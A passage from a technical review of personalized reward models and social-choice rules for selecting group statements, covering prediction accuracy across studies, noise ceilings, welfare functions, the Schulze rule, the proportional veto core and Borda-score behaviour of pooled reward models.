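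The gains may also be small because chatbot answers often differ in quality and nearly everyone prefers the better one, which the pooled model already predicts. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, tried to remove this effect by generating pairs of good answers, only one of which met the particular person's criteria. VPL scored between 58% and 67%, depending on the subject, and the pooled model between 58% and 61%. But the dataset has only one question per person, so methods that learn from repeated choices have little to learn from. The answers in each pair were also not quite equal in quality. Human judges rated those that missed the person's criteria about half a point less helpful on a five-point scale, and some general reward models scored above 70% with no information about the person.

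None of these tests includes a person's written opinion on the question, so they do not show whether one would predict approval better than a vector. They do show that a few choices on unrelated subjects improve a pooled model's predictions very little. Members of a group deciding on a speed limit would have to supply such choices as well as their opinions, and this would improve the predictions by perhaps a point.

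### Drawing out the person's values in a dialogue

The methods described so far assume that people already have settled preferences, but people may form their preferences on an unfamiliar question only as they think about it. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) presents a system built around this idea, called Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment. In the main study, 21 people at the University of Waterloo watched a simulated agent collect apples on a small grid divided into four orchards, each belonging to a different agent, and had to say whether the agent they watched behaved respectfully.

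The system sorts recorded episodes into clusters and shows the participant a typical one from each. The participant judges each episode and explains why. GPT-3.5 then suggests which features the participant seems to be using, and others that might matter. The participant responds to these suggestions and can revise their judgements.

Next, the language model estimates how likely the participant is to call each of some further episodes respectful or disrespectful. The system asks about the episode with the greatest uncertainty, defined as one minus the gap between the two probabilities. An episode at 55% and 45% has an uncertainty of 0.9, while one at 95% and 5% has an uncertainty of 0.1. From then on, the language model reads the whole conversation before it judges a new episode on the participant's behalf, without anyone training a separate model for that person.

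The dialogue took 16 minutes on average. Blair and colleagues compared the full system with a version that collected judgements and explanations but left out the reflective exchange. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on respectful and disrespectful episodes, was 68% for the full system and 59% for the simpler one (95% confidence interval for the gain: 5 to 13 points). A small neural network trained on 30 judgements from a single participant also scored 59%. The same kind of network trained on everyone's judgements scored 48%, no better than guessing, because participants had different ideas of respect. One participant considered only whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, and three others weighed seven features each.

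A second study asked nine people how a self-driving car should act when every option would harm someone. The full system scored 65% and the simpler one 53%, although with so few people the interval for the gain ran from 4 to 27 points. These participants agreed more than those in the first study, and a network trained on their pooled judgements, 30 from each person, reached 77%. The dialogue was therefore most useful where people disagreed and had given few judgements. Both studies used a few people from one university and a language model that is now several generations old, so the size of the gain may not carry over to newer systems.

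A dialogue can capture reasons, exceptions and changes of mind that a list of past choices cannot. A newcomer needs no earlier ratings, but each subject takes a quarter of an hour, about three times as long as Bakker and colleagues allowed for an opinion. The language model's suggestions also influence the answers. In interviews, several participants described reconsidering what respect meant after the system had proposed other features. Blair and colleagues see this as helpful reflection. In a political dispute, however, the model would suggest considerations to the people whose approval it then predicts, and a slant in its suggestions could shift both their opinions and the predictions.

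Blair and colleagues leave combining several people's models to future work. *Deliberative Machines*, a University of Waterloo thesis, includes their system and also proposes a method for writing fair consensus statements. That method returns to deriving each member's preferences from their opinions.

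## How accurately individual approval is predicted

Published accuracy for predicting one person's approval ranges from little better than guessing to nearly 90%. The more dependable results for newcomers in PRISM were between 60% and 65%, while GPT-4o correctly ordered 87% of pairs when predicting how people would rate statements about abortion. Much of the gap comes from differences in what the models had to predict, how much information they had about each person, and which pairs the researchers counted.

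### Four measures

Suppose someone rates four statements 6, 5, 3 and 1 on a seven-point scale, and a model predicted 4.5, 4.8, 3.2 and 2.5. The four statements make six pairs. The model orders the top two incorrectly and the other five pairs correctly, so its pairwise accuracy is 5/6, or 83%.

Mean absolute error is the average distance between prediction and rating. The distances here are 1.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 1.5, which average 0.85 points. Adding two points to every prediction would raise the error to 2.0 but leave pairwise accuracy at 83%. A program can also have a low error without distinguishing between outputs. If someone's ratings are evenly split between 3, 4 and 5, a program that always predicts 4 will be off by only two thirds of a point on average. Scores from Bradley–Terry training have no fixed zero, so researchers cannot compare them directly with ratings and usually report pairwise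 accuracy instead.

Rank correlation compares the order of two lists. It is 1 if the order is the same, 0 if the lists are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The usual version, Spearman's, is

1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of items. In the example, two statements are each one place out, which gives 1 − 12/60, or 0.8.

Correlations look worse than accuracies for the same performance, because random guessing gives a correlation of 0 but an accuracy of 50%. If ratings and predictions are roughly bell-shaped, a rank correlation of 0.3 corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of about 60%, 0.5 to about 67% and 0.8 to about 80%. A model with a correlation of 0.3 therefore performs about as well as a typical model on PRISM.

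A model is well calibrated if its predictions match what people do on average. When it gives a 70% chance that a person will choose one option in a pair, the person should choose that option about 70% of the time. If it predicts ratings, statements with predictions near 4 should receive an average rating of about 4. A model can be well calibrated but useless, for example if it gives every pair a 50% chance.

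### The noise ceiling

Even the best possible predictor would make mistakes, because people do not always repeat their own choices. Suppose people compare the same two statements on two occasions and choose the same one 82% of the time. The noise ceiling, the highest accuracy any predictor could reach, is then between 82% and 90%, depending on how evenly the inconsistency is spread across people and comparisons.

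If each person has a 90% chance of choosing one output in every pair and a 10% chance of choosing the other, they will repeat 82% of their choices (0.9² + 0.1²), and a predictor that always names the likelier choice will be right 90% of the time. If instead 64% of choices are firm and the other 36% are coin tosses, people will still repeat 82% of their choices (64% plus half of 36%), but the best possible predictor will be right only 82% of the time. In that case, a model with 80% accuracy is within two percentage points of the best possible.

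Inconsistent ratings limit how accurately a person's approval can be predicted. Bakker and colleagues could have estimated this limit, since every participant rated every candidate twice, but they used the second ratings to screen out inconsistent participants. The screening raised the limit for the people who remained, so the study's accuracies describe people who are easier than average to predict.

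A model can predict a person's ratings more accurately than other people's ratings do. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) asked 1,079 Americans how strongly posts on X expressed each of 19 values, such as humility or tradition. Two people's ratings of the same post had an average rank correlation of 0.201, and one person's ratings correlated at 0.260 with the average of everyone else's. GPT-4o's predictions correlated with individual ratings at 0.165 without further training, and at 0.294 after training on posts that people had rated similarly. A second model, which combined the trained GPT-4o's output with the person's answers to 25 extra questions, reached 0.334.

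Those 25 answers would not have helped if the disagreement had been only noise, so some of it must have come from stable differences in how people read the posts, which a model can learn. The study concerns perception rather than approval, but the same reasoning applies to approval, since two people who disagree about a smoking ban may each be consistent.

### Popular texts and generous raters

A model can order many pairs correctly without using any information about individual tastes, because some statements are more popular with nearly everyone and some people rate everything higher than others do. The table shows made-up ratings from two people.

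| | Statement A | Statement B |
|---|---|---|
| Generous rater | 6 | 4 |
| Strict rater | 4 | 2 |

A predictor can put all these ratings in the right order using only the facts that statement A is more popular and that one rater is more generous. If the strict rater had given A a 2 and B a 4, the same predictor would have put that person's ratings in the wrong order. To get both people right, it would need to use what each of them thinks about the content of the statements.

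When ranking outputs for a group, the most important information is how each member's preferences among statements differ from other people's. A model that has learned only which statements are popular would pick the same winner from the same candidates for every group, as a pooled reward model does. Knowing how generous each rater is doesn't help either, because a generous rater scores all the candidates higher.

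The simplest test of personalization compares a personalized model with one that has the same training but no information about the person. On PRISM, the two newer methods from the last section beat pooled models by 0.7 and 1.4 percentage points. In Epstein and colleagues' study, personal information raised the correlation from 0.294 to 0.334. In all these cases, the model without personal information already achieved most of the personalized model's accuracy.

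### GPT-4o and the abortion survey

*Generative Social Choice* gives a rather different picture. In its survey, 100 US residents answered several open questions about abortion and wrote a short statement summing up their opinion. They then read five statements written by GPT-4o, each setting out a distinct position in three sentences. They rated how well each one captured their view, from "very poorly" (0) to "exceptionally" (6), and explained each rating.

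The predictor is GPT-4o with no further training. Its prompt, laid out like a questionnaire, lists the open questions with the participant's answers, then four of the five statements with the participant's ratings and explanations, and finally the fifth statement with the rating missing. GPT-4o estimates how likely the participant is to give each rating from 0 to 6, and the prediction is the average of these ratings weighted by their probabilities. For example, a 20% chance of a 3, 50% of a 4 and 30% of a 5 gives a prediction of 4.1. Fractional predictions produce fewer ties than whole numbers would.

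The researchers left out each participant's five statements one at a time, which gave 500 predictions. The mean absolute error was 0.93 on the seven-point scale, and the average prediction rose roughly in line with the actual rating. The predictor correctly ordered 86.7% of the pairs with different actual ratings. Most mistakes involved ratings one step apart, and it rarely misordered pairs with a larger gap.

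The 500 predictions make 124,750 possible pairs, and in about four fifths of them both the person and the statement differ. The popularity of the statements and the generosity of the participants could both help with those pairs, so the researchers also looked at narrower sets. Accuracy was 83.3% when both ratings concerned the same statement, so that popularity could not help, and 87.4% when both came from the same participant, so that generosity could not help. They concluded that the predictor captures how a particular person responds to a particular statement.

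That is probably right, but the two checks do not quite prove it. Each check rules out one shortcut but not the other, and a predictor that used both shortcuts would pass both checks on the ratings in the table above. Ratings like those are unlikely on abortion, since people on opposite sides presumably ranked the five statements in roughly opposite orders. A stricter check would compare GPT-4o with a program that predicts each participant's rating of a statement as the average rating from the other 99 participants. The paper instead compares GPT-4o with a constant prediction, which scores 50%.

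The 87.4% figure is the most relevant of these for choosing a group's statement because it concerns how one person would rank several statements. It comes from at most 1,000 pairs and 100 people, all on one subject.

### Reward models for group statements

Bakker and colleagues measured pairwise accuracy on the ratings from their evaluation sessions, leaving out only ties. The sessions covered new questions, some of them on topics absent from the training data. They compared the reward model with six simple baselines:

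- always choosing the longer candidate;
- choosing the candidate that shares more single words with the participant's opinion;
- choosing the one that shares more two-word sequences with it;
- choosing the one with the longest run of words in the same order as in the opinion, allowing gaps;
- BLEU, a measure from machine translation that counts shared sequences of several lengths and penalizes short texts;
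- tf-idf, which compares the vocabulary of the two texts and gives more weight to unusual words.

The reward models from both rounds of training beat all six. The paper shows the accuracies in a chart and gives a number only for the gain from the second round, about 1%. That round increased the training data by more than half. The researchers trained each model only once, because of its size, so a difference of 1% could partly be luck. If the gain is real, its small size may mean that the model was close to the noise ceiling, or that a paragraph of opinion does not contain much more that would help. Asking people for more information would improve the predictions only in the second case.

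Five of the six baselines rely on shared words, and the sixth uses only length. A model must do more than match vocabulary to beat them, but one that had learned only which statements people generally like might do so. The baselines do not include a reward model trained on the same pairs with the opinions removed, which would have shown whether the opinions improve the predictions.

There is some indirect evidence that statements fit the people whose opinions went into them, rather than simply pleasing everyone. Some statements in the evaluation drew on only three or four of the five opinions in a group. People whose opinions the system had left out agreed with those statements less, by 0.47 points on the seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.73). Their quality ratings differed by only 0.10, which could easily be chance. But the language model that wrote the candidates also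 read the opinions, so the reward model may explain only part of the difference in agreement.

Tessler and colleagues tested whether Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger general model, could replace the trained reward model in the Habermas Machine. They gave it the question and a participant's opinion and asked it to rank the candidate statements, using two different prompts. Its rankings were better than chance but worse than the reward model's. The same was true of the group rankings from simulated elections.

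This result doesn't necessarily conflict with GPT-4o's success on abortion, because the conditions were very different. GPT-4o had four of the participant's earlier ratings, with reasons, and the statements took distinct positions. Gemini had one paragraph and had to rank statements that a model had written to please the same group. The small model had also learned from thousands of rankings what British participants like in a group statement, which could have given it an advantage even if it used the individual opinions no better than Gemini did. Gemini 1.5 Pro dates from 2024, and a current model might do better.

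### Weaker results from 2025 and 2026

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested general models on a similar task at a larger scale. Language models summarized public opinions on ten questions, and 4,500 Americans judged the 750 summaries. Each person wrote an opinion, then rated one summary from 1 to 5 for how well it represented that opinion, how informative and neutral it was, and whether it was fit for policymakers to use. They also compared it with a second summary. Language models then made the same judgements from the same material. The models' judgements correlated with people's at no more than 0.4 on all four qualities, and the best correlations for representation and fitness for policy were about 0.30 to 0.35.

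They also trained a small model that reads a question, one person's opinion and one summary, the same input that Bakker and colleagues' reward model takes. Its correlation with people's judgements, averaged over the four qualities, was about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the next best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The small model took 0.03 seconds per judgement, while most language models took more than eight. A group of five with sixteen candidate summaries requires 80 predictions. If the system makes them one after another, they take about two and a half seconds with the small model and more than ten minutes with most language models.

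The comparison somewhat favours the small model. The researchers randomly split the 4,500 sets of judgements into 3,600 for training and 900 for testing. Six people had judged each summary, so almost every summary in the test also appeared in the training data with someone else's ratings. The model could have learned that a summary was popular and predicted that the next person would rate it well. Bakker and colleagues avoided this by setting aside whole questions for testing.

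General models have also done poorly at judging personalized answers. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) showed three annotators pairs of chatbot answers, one generic and one that used facts about a real user, such as an occupation or an interest. The annotators rated which they preferred on a five-point scale. The best of five language models had a rank correlation of about 0.37 with these ratings, and reward models trained on the ratings reached about 0.3.

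The annotators correlated with one another at only 0.325, which partly explains the models' low correlations with them. If the annotators share a common standard and differ only by noise, a model that had learned the standard perfectly would correlate at √0.325, or 0.57, with any one of them. The models were still well short of that. Several also consistently gave higher scores to answers that openly mentioned a fact about the user, with openings such as "Given your interest in machine learning", while the annotators hardly cared. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked such answers down. These biases change the order of the answers, unlike a general tendency to rate too high. The larger limitation is that the annotators were guessing what would suit someone else, so the study does not measure how well a model predicts the person's own approval.

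Personalized RewardBench, the benchmark by Ma and colleagues, avoids noisy ratings by counting as preferred whichever answer followed a list of what the person wanted. Gemini 3 Flash wrote both answers to each of the 2,830 questions. The best score in any of the three subject areas was 75.94%, from Gemini 3 Flash with no information about the person. When the researchers gave it the list, it scored between 97.8% and 99.1%. Those scores are an upper limit for an artificial task, in which preferences never waver and the same model writes and judges the answers.

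A model that cannot tell one person from another scored 76% by favoring popular answers, even though the test was designed to exclude the effect of popularity. Ma and colleagues explain that many personal wishes are also common ones. For one question about a problem at work, the list included talking to a supervisor, which most readers would think good advice. The style of the answers also helps identify the right one. A simple classifier that used only the frequency of words like "the" and "of" picked the right answer 61% to 65% of the time, about as often as several of the personalized reward models.

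Information about the person had mixed effects on this benchmark. Adding the person's past questions directly to the input made general reward models worse, but results improved when a separate model first used the history to infer what the person would want. With reward models trained for the purpose, a written summary of the person's history raised the average accuracy of an ordinary Bradley–Terry model from 59.2% to 61.1% when it was built on a language model with 8 billion parameters, but lowered it from 70.4% to 68.5% with a 3-billion-parameter version.

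### Brazilian voters

In *Large language models (LLMs) as agents for augmented democracy*, Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024) predicted people's choices between actual policies. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, volunteers on a website chose between pairs of proposals from the programmes of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. The data contain 8,719 choices by 267 people among 67 proposals. They trained six language models on half the participants and predicted the choices of the other half from their age, sex, education, location and political orientation. The best model, LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters, was right 76.7% of the time, and three others scored about 70%. BERT, an older and smaller model, scored 50.8%, which is no better than guessing.

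The researchers mainly compared the models with a "bundle rule", which assumes that people on the left always choose Lula's proposals and people on the right always choose Bolsonaro's. For left-wing participants and proposals from Lula's programme, the rule was right 71% of the time, and each of the six models was right at least 80% of the time. The models scored between 65% and 77% on pairs from the same programme, where the rule can't predict a choice.

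The models thus learned more than party loyalty, but much of what they learned may have been which proposals were popular. The participants differed between training and testing, but the 67 proposals were the same. A model could learn from the half of participants used for training that people of every kind prefer cheap medicines to an obscure reform, and predict the same preference for the other half. Consistent with this explanation, the researchers found that dropping some of the personal details hardly affected how well the models reproduced the preferences of the whole group. They did not compare the models with a rule that always picks the proposal with more support among the training participants.

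### Which figures are comparable

The table gives all these results as pairwise accuracies, with the correlations converted by the rough rule given earlier.

| Study | What the model predicts | What it receives about the person | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Generative Social Choice* | How well a statement captures the person's view | Written answers and four ratings on the same subject | 87% |
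| Gudiño and colleagues | Choice between two policies | Demographic details and political orientation | 77% |
| Ma and colleagues | Which answer meets the person's wishes | Nothing | 72–76% |
| *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* | Rating of a summary | One written opinion | about 67% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Someone else's preference between two answers | Facts about the user | about 63% |
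| Cai and colleagues; Lee and colleagues | Preferred chatbot answer in PRISM | Past choices on other subjects | 62–65% |

Accuracy varies partly because the tasks differ. Whether someone will endorse a statement on abortion depends heavily on which side they take, which they have usually stated. Their preference between two competent chatbot answers may depend on tone or length, which few people think to describe. Accuracy also varies with how much information is available about the person and how relevant it is. Four ratings on the same subject, with reasons, should help far more than twenty choices on unrelated subjects.

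The choice of pairs can matter as much as either. A predictor might be right 95% of the time when a person's two ratings are far apart and 60% of the time when they are close. It would score 88% on a test where four fifths of the pairs are far apart, but 67% on a test where only one fifth are. The five abortion statements took distinct positions by design. The sixteen candidates that a language model writes for one group, all from the same opinions, are likely to be much closer together, so the 87% probably overestimates how well GPT-4o would rank them.

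Comparisons between models on the same pairs are therefore much more reliable than comparisons between studies. The small trained models beat general models on the same pairs in both the Habermas Machine and the study of summaries, although overlap between training and test data may have enlarged their lead in the study of summaries. The small gain from adding past choices on PRISM was also measured on the same pairs. The 87% and the 62–65% are not comparable, so their difference is not evidence that written opinions predict approval better than past choices do.

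Bakker and colleagues' own study comes closest to the group method, because it used new questions, newly recruited people and statements written for their groups. It lacks a model trained without the opinions, which would show how much the opinions improve prediction, and an estimate of the noise ceiling, which would show how much prediction could still improve. Tessler and colleagues have published the training data for the Habermas Machine, so other researchers could train a reward model on the same rankings with the opinions deleted and measure the difference in accuracy.

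## Combining predicted approvals into a group ranking

The personalized reward model produces a grid of scores, with a row for each candidate and a column for each member. Better predictions would not settle how to turn the grid into one choice, because sensible rules can pick different winners from the same scores. The table shows made-up scores for three candidates and a group of five. The scores look like ratings on the seven-point scale for readability, but a real reward model's scores have no such labels.

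| Candidate | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Member 4 | Member 5 | Mean | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 5.2 | 2,592 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.8 | 2,500 | 4 |
| C | 7 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 5.0 | 1,372 | 2 |

Four of the five group members like output A and one dislikes it. Nobody strongly likes or dislikes B. Three members love C and the other two dislike it.

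### Welfare functions with an adjustable concern for inequality

Bakker and colleagues took their rules from welfare economics, which has long studied how to turn individual well-being into a measure for a whole society. They used a family of social welfare functions that differ only in one number, α:

W = ((u_1^(1−α) + u_2^(1−α) + … + u_n^(1−α)) / n)^(1/(1−α))

Here u_1 to u_n are the members' predicted approvals, and α ≥ 0 measures aversion to inequality. The higher α is, the more a point counts when it goes to a member with a low score.

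Three cases of the formula have names. With α = 0, it is the plain average, or utilitarian rule. With α = 1, it would divide by zero, so the family uses the value the formula approaches as α nears 1, which is the nth root of the product of the members' scores. This is the Nash rule. The table shows the product without the root, since taking the root does not change the order of the candidates. As α grows without limit, the result approaches the lowest score in the group. Economists name this rule after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for the arrangement that is best for whoever is worst off.

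Ranking by the mean puts A first, and so does ranking by the product, but only narrowly. Switching from A to B would lower the first four members' scores by a sixth each, which cuts the product to 48%. It would also double the fifth member's score, which brings the product back up to 96%. Ranking by the minimum puts B first, because the least satisfied member scores 4 under B and 2 under the others.

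The winner changes from A to B at an α of about 1.08, just above the Nash rule's value of 1. At α = 2, B scores 4.8, A scores 4.3 and C scores 3.5. C does not win at any value of α. The lowest member score is 2 for both A and C, but the two lowest add up to 8 for A and 4 for C. The totals for the lowest three, the lowest four and the whole group are also higher for A. Therefore, any rule that treats members alike and gives a point at least as much weight when it goes to someone worse off will never rank C above A.

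The rule is applied after training, so a developer can change α without retraining either model. Bakker and colleagues drew α at random from a lognormal distribution in the training sessions so that the reward model would work with a range of rules. When they later compared the three named rules, they found no reliable difference in how people rated the results. The next section examines this finding.

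### What pairwise training leaves undetermined

These welfare functions assume that a score of 2 means the same for every member. Altering one member's scores could change the order of the candidates, though doubling everyone's would not. Bakker and colleagues say that, "for simplicity", they treat preferences as cardinal, meaning that the size of a gap between scores matters, and as comparable between people. Their training method does not make the scores comparable.

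The loss depends only on the differences between one person's scores, so adding 4 to all of the fifth member's scores does not change how well the model fits the data.

| Candidate | Members 1–4 | Member 5 | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6 |
| B | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 8 | 5.6 | 5 |
| C | 7, 7, 7, 2 | 6 | 5.8 | 2 |

The fifth member still prefers B by two points and rates A and C equally. Each candidate's mean has risen by 0.8, so the order by mean is unchanged. But the minimum rule now chooses A, because the fifth member's scores are no longer the lowest and the other members' scores set each candidate's minimum. The minimum rule is supposed to protect the worst-off member, but scores from pairwise training don't reliably identify that person.

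The ranking by product also depends on the added number. Subtracting 1 from the fifth member's scores makes B the winner, with 1,875 to A's 1,296. Larger changes can make the ranking meaningless, because a reward model's output can be negative. If the model subtracts 3 from the scores of both the fourth and the fifth member, C has two negative scores, which multiply to a positive number, and C wins with 343 to B's 250 and A's −648. For many other values of α, the formula is undefined for negative scores. At α = 0.5, for example, it takes the square root of each score, and a negative number has no real square root.

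Bakker and colleagues do not say whether they rescaled the scores or how they handled negative ones. Their random values of α would almost never have been whole numbers, so either the software converted the scores to positive numbers first or all the scores happened to be positive. The paper's main results use the mean, so the omission does not affect them, but it makes the three rules harder to compare because the Rawlsian and Nash versions may have depended on arbitrary constants.

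One possible remedy is to replace each score r with e^r, which is always positive. Adding a constant to one member's scores then multiplies all of that member's converted scores by the same factor, so the order of the products stays the same. But the product of e^r across members is e raised to the sum of their scores, so this version of the Nash rule always ranks outputs in the same order as the mean of the raw scores and loses the extra concern for people with low scores.

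Another remedy is to subtract each member's average score over the candidates from each of their scores. In the original example, this turns the fifth member's scores into −0.7, 1.3 and −0.7 for A, B and C. The first three members each score B at −1, so B's minimum is −1, A's is −0.7, and the rule chooses A. The result no longer depends on the arbitrary constant, but it can change if the language model writes a different set of candidates. The method also treats everyone as equally satisfied on average, which hides the difference between a person who dislikes every candidate and one who likes them all.

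A labelled scale would help more. The GPT-4o predictor in *Generative Social Choice* uses one, so every member's scores refer to the same set of labels. Comparing scores between members still requires assuming that two people mean the same thing by the same label.

The spread of a member's scores causes a further difficulty, which also affects the mean. Bradley–Terry training infers how strong a preference is from how consistently a person acts on it. A four-point lead means the person would choose the leading candidate 98% of the time, and a two-point lead means 88%. Suppose the fourth member dislikes C as much as before but clicks a little carelessly, and so chooses A over C in 88% of comparisons rather than 98%. If the same happens with the other pairs, training halves the spread of this member's scores, from 6, 5 and 2 to, say, 3, 2.5 and 1.

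The group's totals are now 23 for A, 21.5 for B and 24 for C, so C has the highest mean. The fourth member still ranks the candidates in the same order and objects just as strongly to C, but the objection counts for half as much. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* makes the same point about its own reward models, in which each person has a list of weights. Multiplying all of a person's weights by a positive number never changes their ranking of candidates. The overall size of the weights represents only how consistently the person chooses.

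Bakker and colleagues' model does not fit each member separately, so it cannot learn that a particular new member is careless. But when it cannot predict from a person's paragraph which candidate they would prefer, its best prediction is close to 50%, so its scores for the candidates should still be close together. Under a mean, members who write clear, forceful opinions would therefore tend to have more influence than members who write vague ones. Giving uncertain predictions less weight is reasonable if the aim is to estimate the group's average approval, but few groups would knowingly give less say to people who express themselves poorly.

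### The election inside the Habermas Machine

Rankings avoid both difficulties because adding a constant to a member's scores, or stretching or compressing them, doesn't change how that member ranks the candidates. The Habermas Machine's simulated election therefore uses only the rankings and gives every member an equal vote.

In the example, the election begins by comparing each pair of candidates.

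| Contest | Prefer the first | Prefer the second | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| C against A | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| C against B | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| A against B | 4 | 1 | 0 |

C beats each rival, which makes it the Condorcet winner. The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze rule, which always selects the Condorcet winner if there is one, so it selects C. No welfare function in Bakker and colleagues' family would select C from these scores.

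The result differs because rankings discard the strength of preferences. The fourth member scores C four points below A, and the first three each score it only one point above A, but each preference counts as one vote. The group would get C, which two of the five members score at 2, although the other three score A only one point lower. If the scores are comparable, this seems a poor choice for a system meant to find common ground. If they are not, the four-point gap may be an artefact of training, and ignoring it is a sensible precaution.

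Some groups have no Condorcet winner. Suppose four more people join, of whom three rank the candidates B, C, A and one ranks them A, B, C. Now A beats B by five votes to four, B beats C by six to three, and C beats A by six to two, so the majority preferences form a cycle.

The Schulze rule resolves the circle by comparing chains of victories. The strength of a chain is the number of winning votes in its weakest link. B beats C with six votes and C beats A with six, so the chain from B to A through C has a strength of 6. The strongest chain from A to B is the direct victory, with a strength of 5, so B ranks above A. B's direct victory over C has a strength of 6, while the strongest chain from C to B goes through A and has a strength of 5, so B also ranks above C and wins. In effect, the rule overrides the narrowest majority, A's five to four over B.

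Several of the sixteen candidates are likely to say nearly the same thing, which could change the result of an election that counted only first choices. In the group of five, C has three first choices, and A and B have one each. If the language model had produced three almost identical versions of C, members 1, 2 and 3 might each have preferred a different one, leaving all five candidates tied with one vote each. Tessler and colleagues chose a rule with a property called independence of clones to prevent this.

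Under the Schulze rule, each version of C still beats A by three votes to one and B by three to two, so one of them wins. Extra copies don't create stronger chains, because each copy has the same victories and defeats against the other candidates as the original. Copying C therefore neither helps nor harms its chances. The welfare functions don't need this protection, because they score each candidate separately. According to *habermas machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong that draws on the research paper's supplement, the researchers also chose the Schulze rule because it is fairly robust to strategic voting.

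The system uses the reward model's predicted rankings to choose one of sixteen candidate statements, and repeats this until it has four. The group members then rank the four themselves, and the system applies the Schulze rule to those rankings to pick the winner. Prediction errors can therefore eliminate a statement before the members see it, but the members have the final vote on the four that remain.

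### Objections to a majority vote

*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* argues that the Schulze rule is a poor choice for finding common ground, because it readily overrides a minority to satisfy even a slight majority. Tessler and colleagues found that minority opinions influenced the group statements on average across their experiments, but this does not protect the minority in any particular group.

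The paper also questions the value of independence of clones. Suppose the language model produces 99 neutral summaries, which voters regard as interchangeable, and one statement that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insult to the summaries, the Schulze rule elects it. The rule in effect treats the 99 summaries as one candidate, so their number gives the minority no extra protection.

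The guarantee is also limited to exact clones, which every voter must treat in the same way. It no longer applies if even one member ranks another candidate between two near-copies, and the paper cites an election in which near-clones changed the Schulze result. The predicted scores for sixteen similar statements may be very close together, so such rankings could be common.

The alternative in the paper is the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin proposed in 1981. A coalition can block a candidate if its members all prefer a large enough share of the other candidates to it. Larger coalitions need a smaller share. A coalition with 30% of the group needs more than 70% of the candidates, and one with 60% needs more than 40%. The core contains every candidate that no coalition can block.

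In the group of five, the first three members make up 60% and all prefer both A and C to B. A and C are 67% of the candidates, so these members can block B, the choice of the minimum rule. The fourth and fifth members make up 40%, so to block C they would both have to prefer more than 60% of the candidates to it. They both prefer B to C, but the fifth member is indifferent between A and C, so they agree on only one candidate in three. A and C therefore both remain. If the fifth member preferred A to C even slightly, the last two members could block C and only A would remain.

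Chooi, Gölz and their coauthors apply this idea to the practically unlimited number of statements that a language model could write. They treat the model's output as a probability distribution and weight a coalition's options by how likely the model is to produce them. Even a small minority could block the insult, because the 99 summaries make up almost all of the distribution. Their algorithm finds a statement in or very near the core by sampling statements and asking voters which one they like least.

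In simulations with statements and preferences that ChatGPT generated for invented people, the algorithm reliably found statements in or near the core, while the Schulze rule and first-choice voting sometimes picked ones far outside it. The results support the theory but do not show how often the Habermas Machine would pick statements far outside the core with real groups. The protection also depends on the language model, because a minority can block a statement only if the model writes enough others that the minority prefers. The researchers acknowledge this and say that voters must find the model's distribution of statements broadly acceptable.

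### The rule inside a pooled reward model

A pooled reward model implicitly ranks texts by Borda score, the average share of comparisons a text wins. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell prove this assuming unlimited data, a completely flexible model, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a small training penalty on large scores, which ensures exactly one best fit.

In the group of five, if no preference counts as half a vote for each side, C wins 70% of its comparisons with A and 60% of those with B, for a Borda score of 65%. A scores 55% and B scores 30%, so a pooled model would rank C first, as the Schulze rule does.

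Unlike the Schulze rule, the Borda score is vulnerable to clones. Suppose the training data contain three nearly identical versions of B instead of one. A beats each version by four votes to one, while C beats each by only three to two. A's average rises to 67.5% and C's falls to 62.5%, so the model now ranks A first. The extra copies of an unpopular text reverse the order of A and C, even though nobody's opinion of either has changed.

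Borda scores also give strong preferences little weight. The three researchers imagine a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college in the United States. Most of its users come from well-off families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a government grant for students from low-income families. A minority need the information badly, so a rule based on average benefit would include it, but the pooled model learns to leave it out.

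They also prove that no method can always avoid this using only anonymous comparisons. In their model, people always choose the option they like better, however small the difference, so the data do not show how much the choice mattered to them. A personalized reward model partly shares this limitation. Its comparisons are labeled by person, but it can still infer the strength of a person's preference only from how consistently similar people make the same choice.

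*Distributional Preference Learning* also offers a partial fix, a model that estimates a range of scores for each text instead of one number. The range is wide when the judges disagreed about the text. The researchers tested this on data in which half of the comparisons rewarded helpful answers and half rewarded harmless ones, with no labels to show which was which. An ordinary pooled model preferred the harmful answer for 25% of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. One version of the new model, which scored each text by the bottom of its range, did so for 13%. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. Scoring by the bottom of the range resembles the minimum rule because it penalizes a text that some judges strongly dislike, but the model still cannot predict which members of a particular group would object.

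### When training ignores a unanimous preference

If everyone in a group prefers one text to another, any reasonable rule should rank the preferred text higher. Economists call this requirement Pareto optimality. The Borda score meets it, so a pooled model that could give each text any score would meet it too. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that a model can fail the requirement if it describes each text by a fixed list of numbers, called features, and computes the score as a weighted sum of them.

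Their proof uses three texts and a near-copy of each. The following version has two features per text and five judges.

| Text | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 |
| a′ | 1.9 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 1 |
| b′ | 0.9 | 1 |
| c | 0 | 0 |
| c′ | −0.1 | 0.05 |

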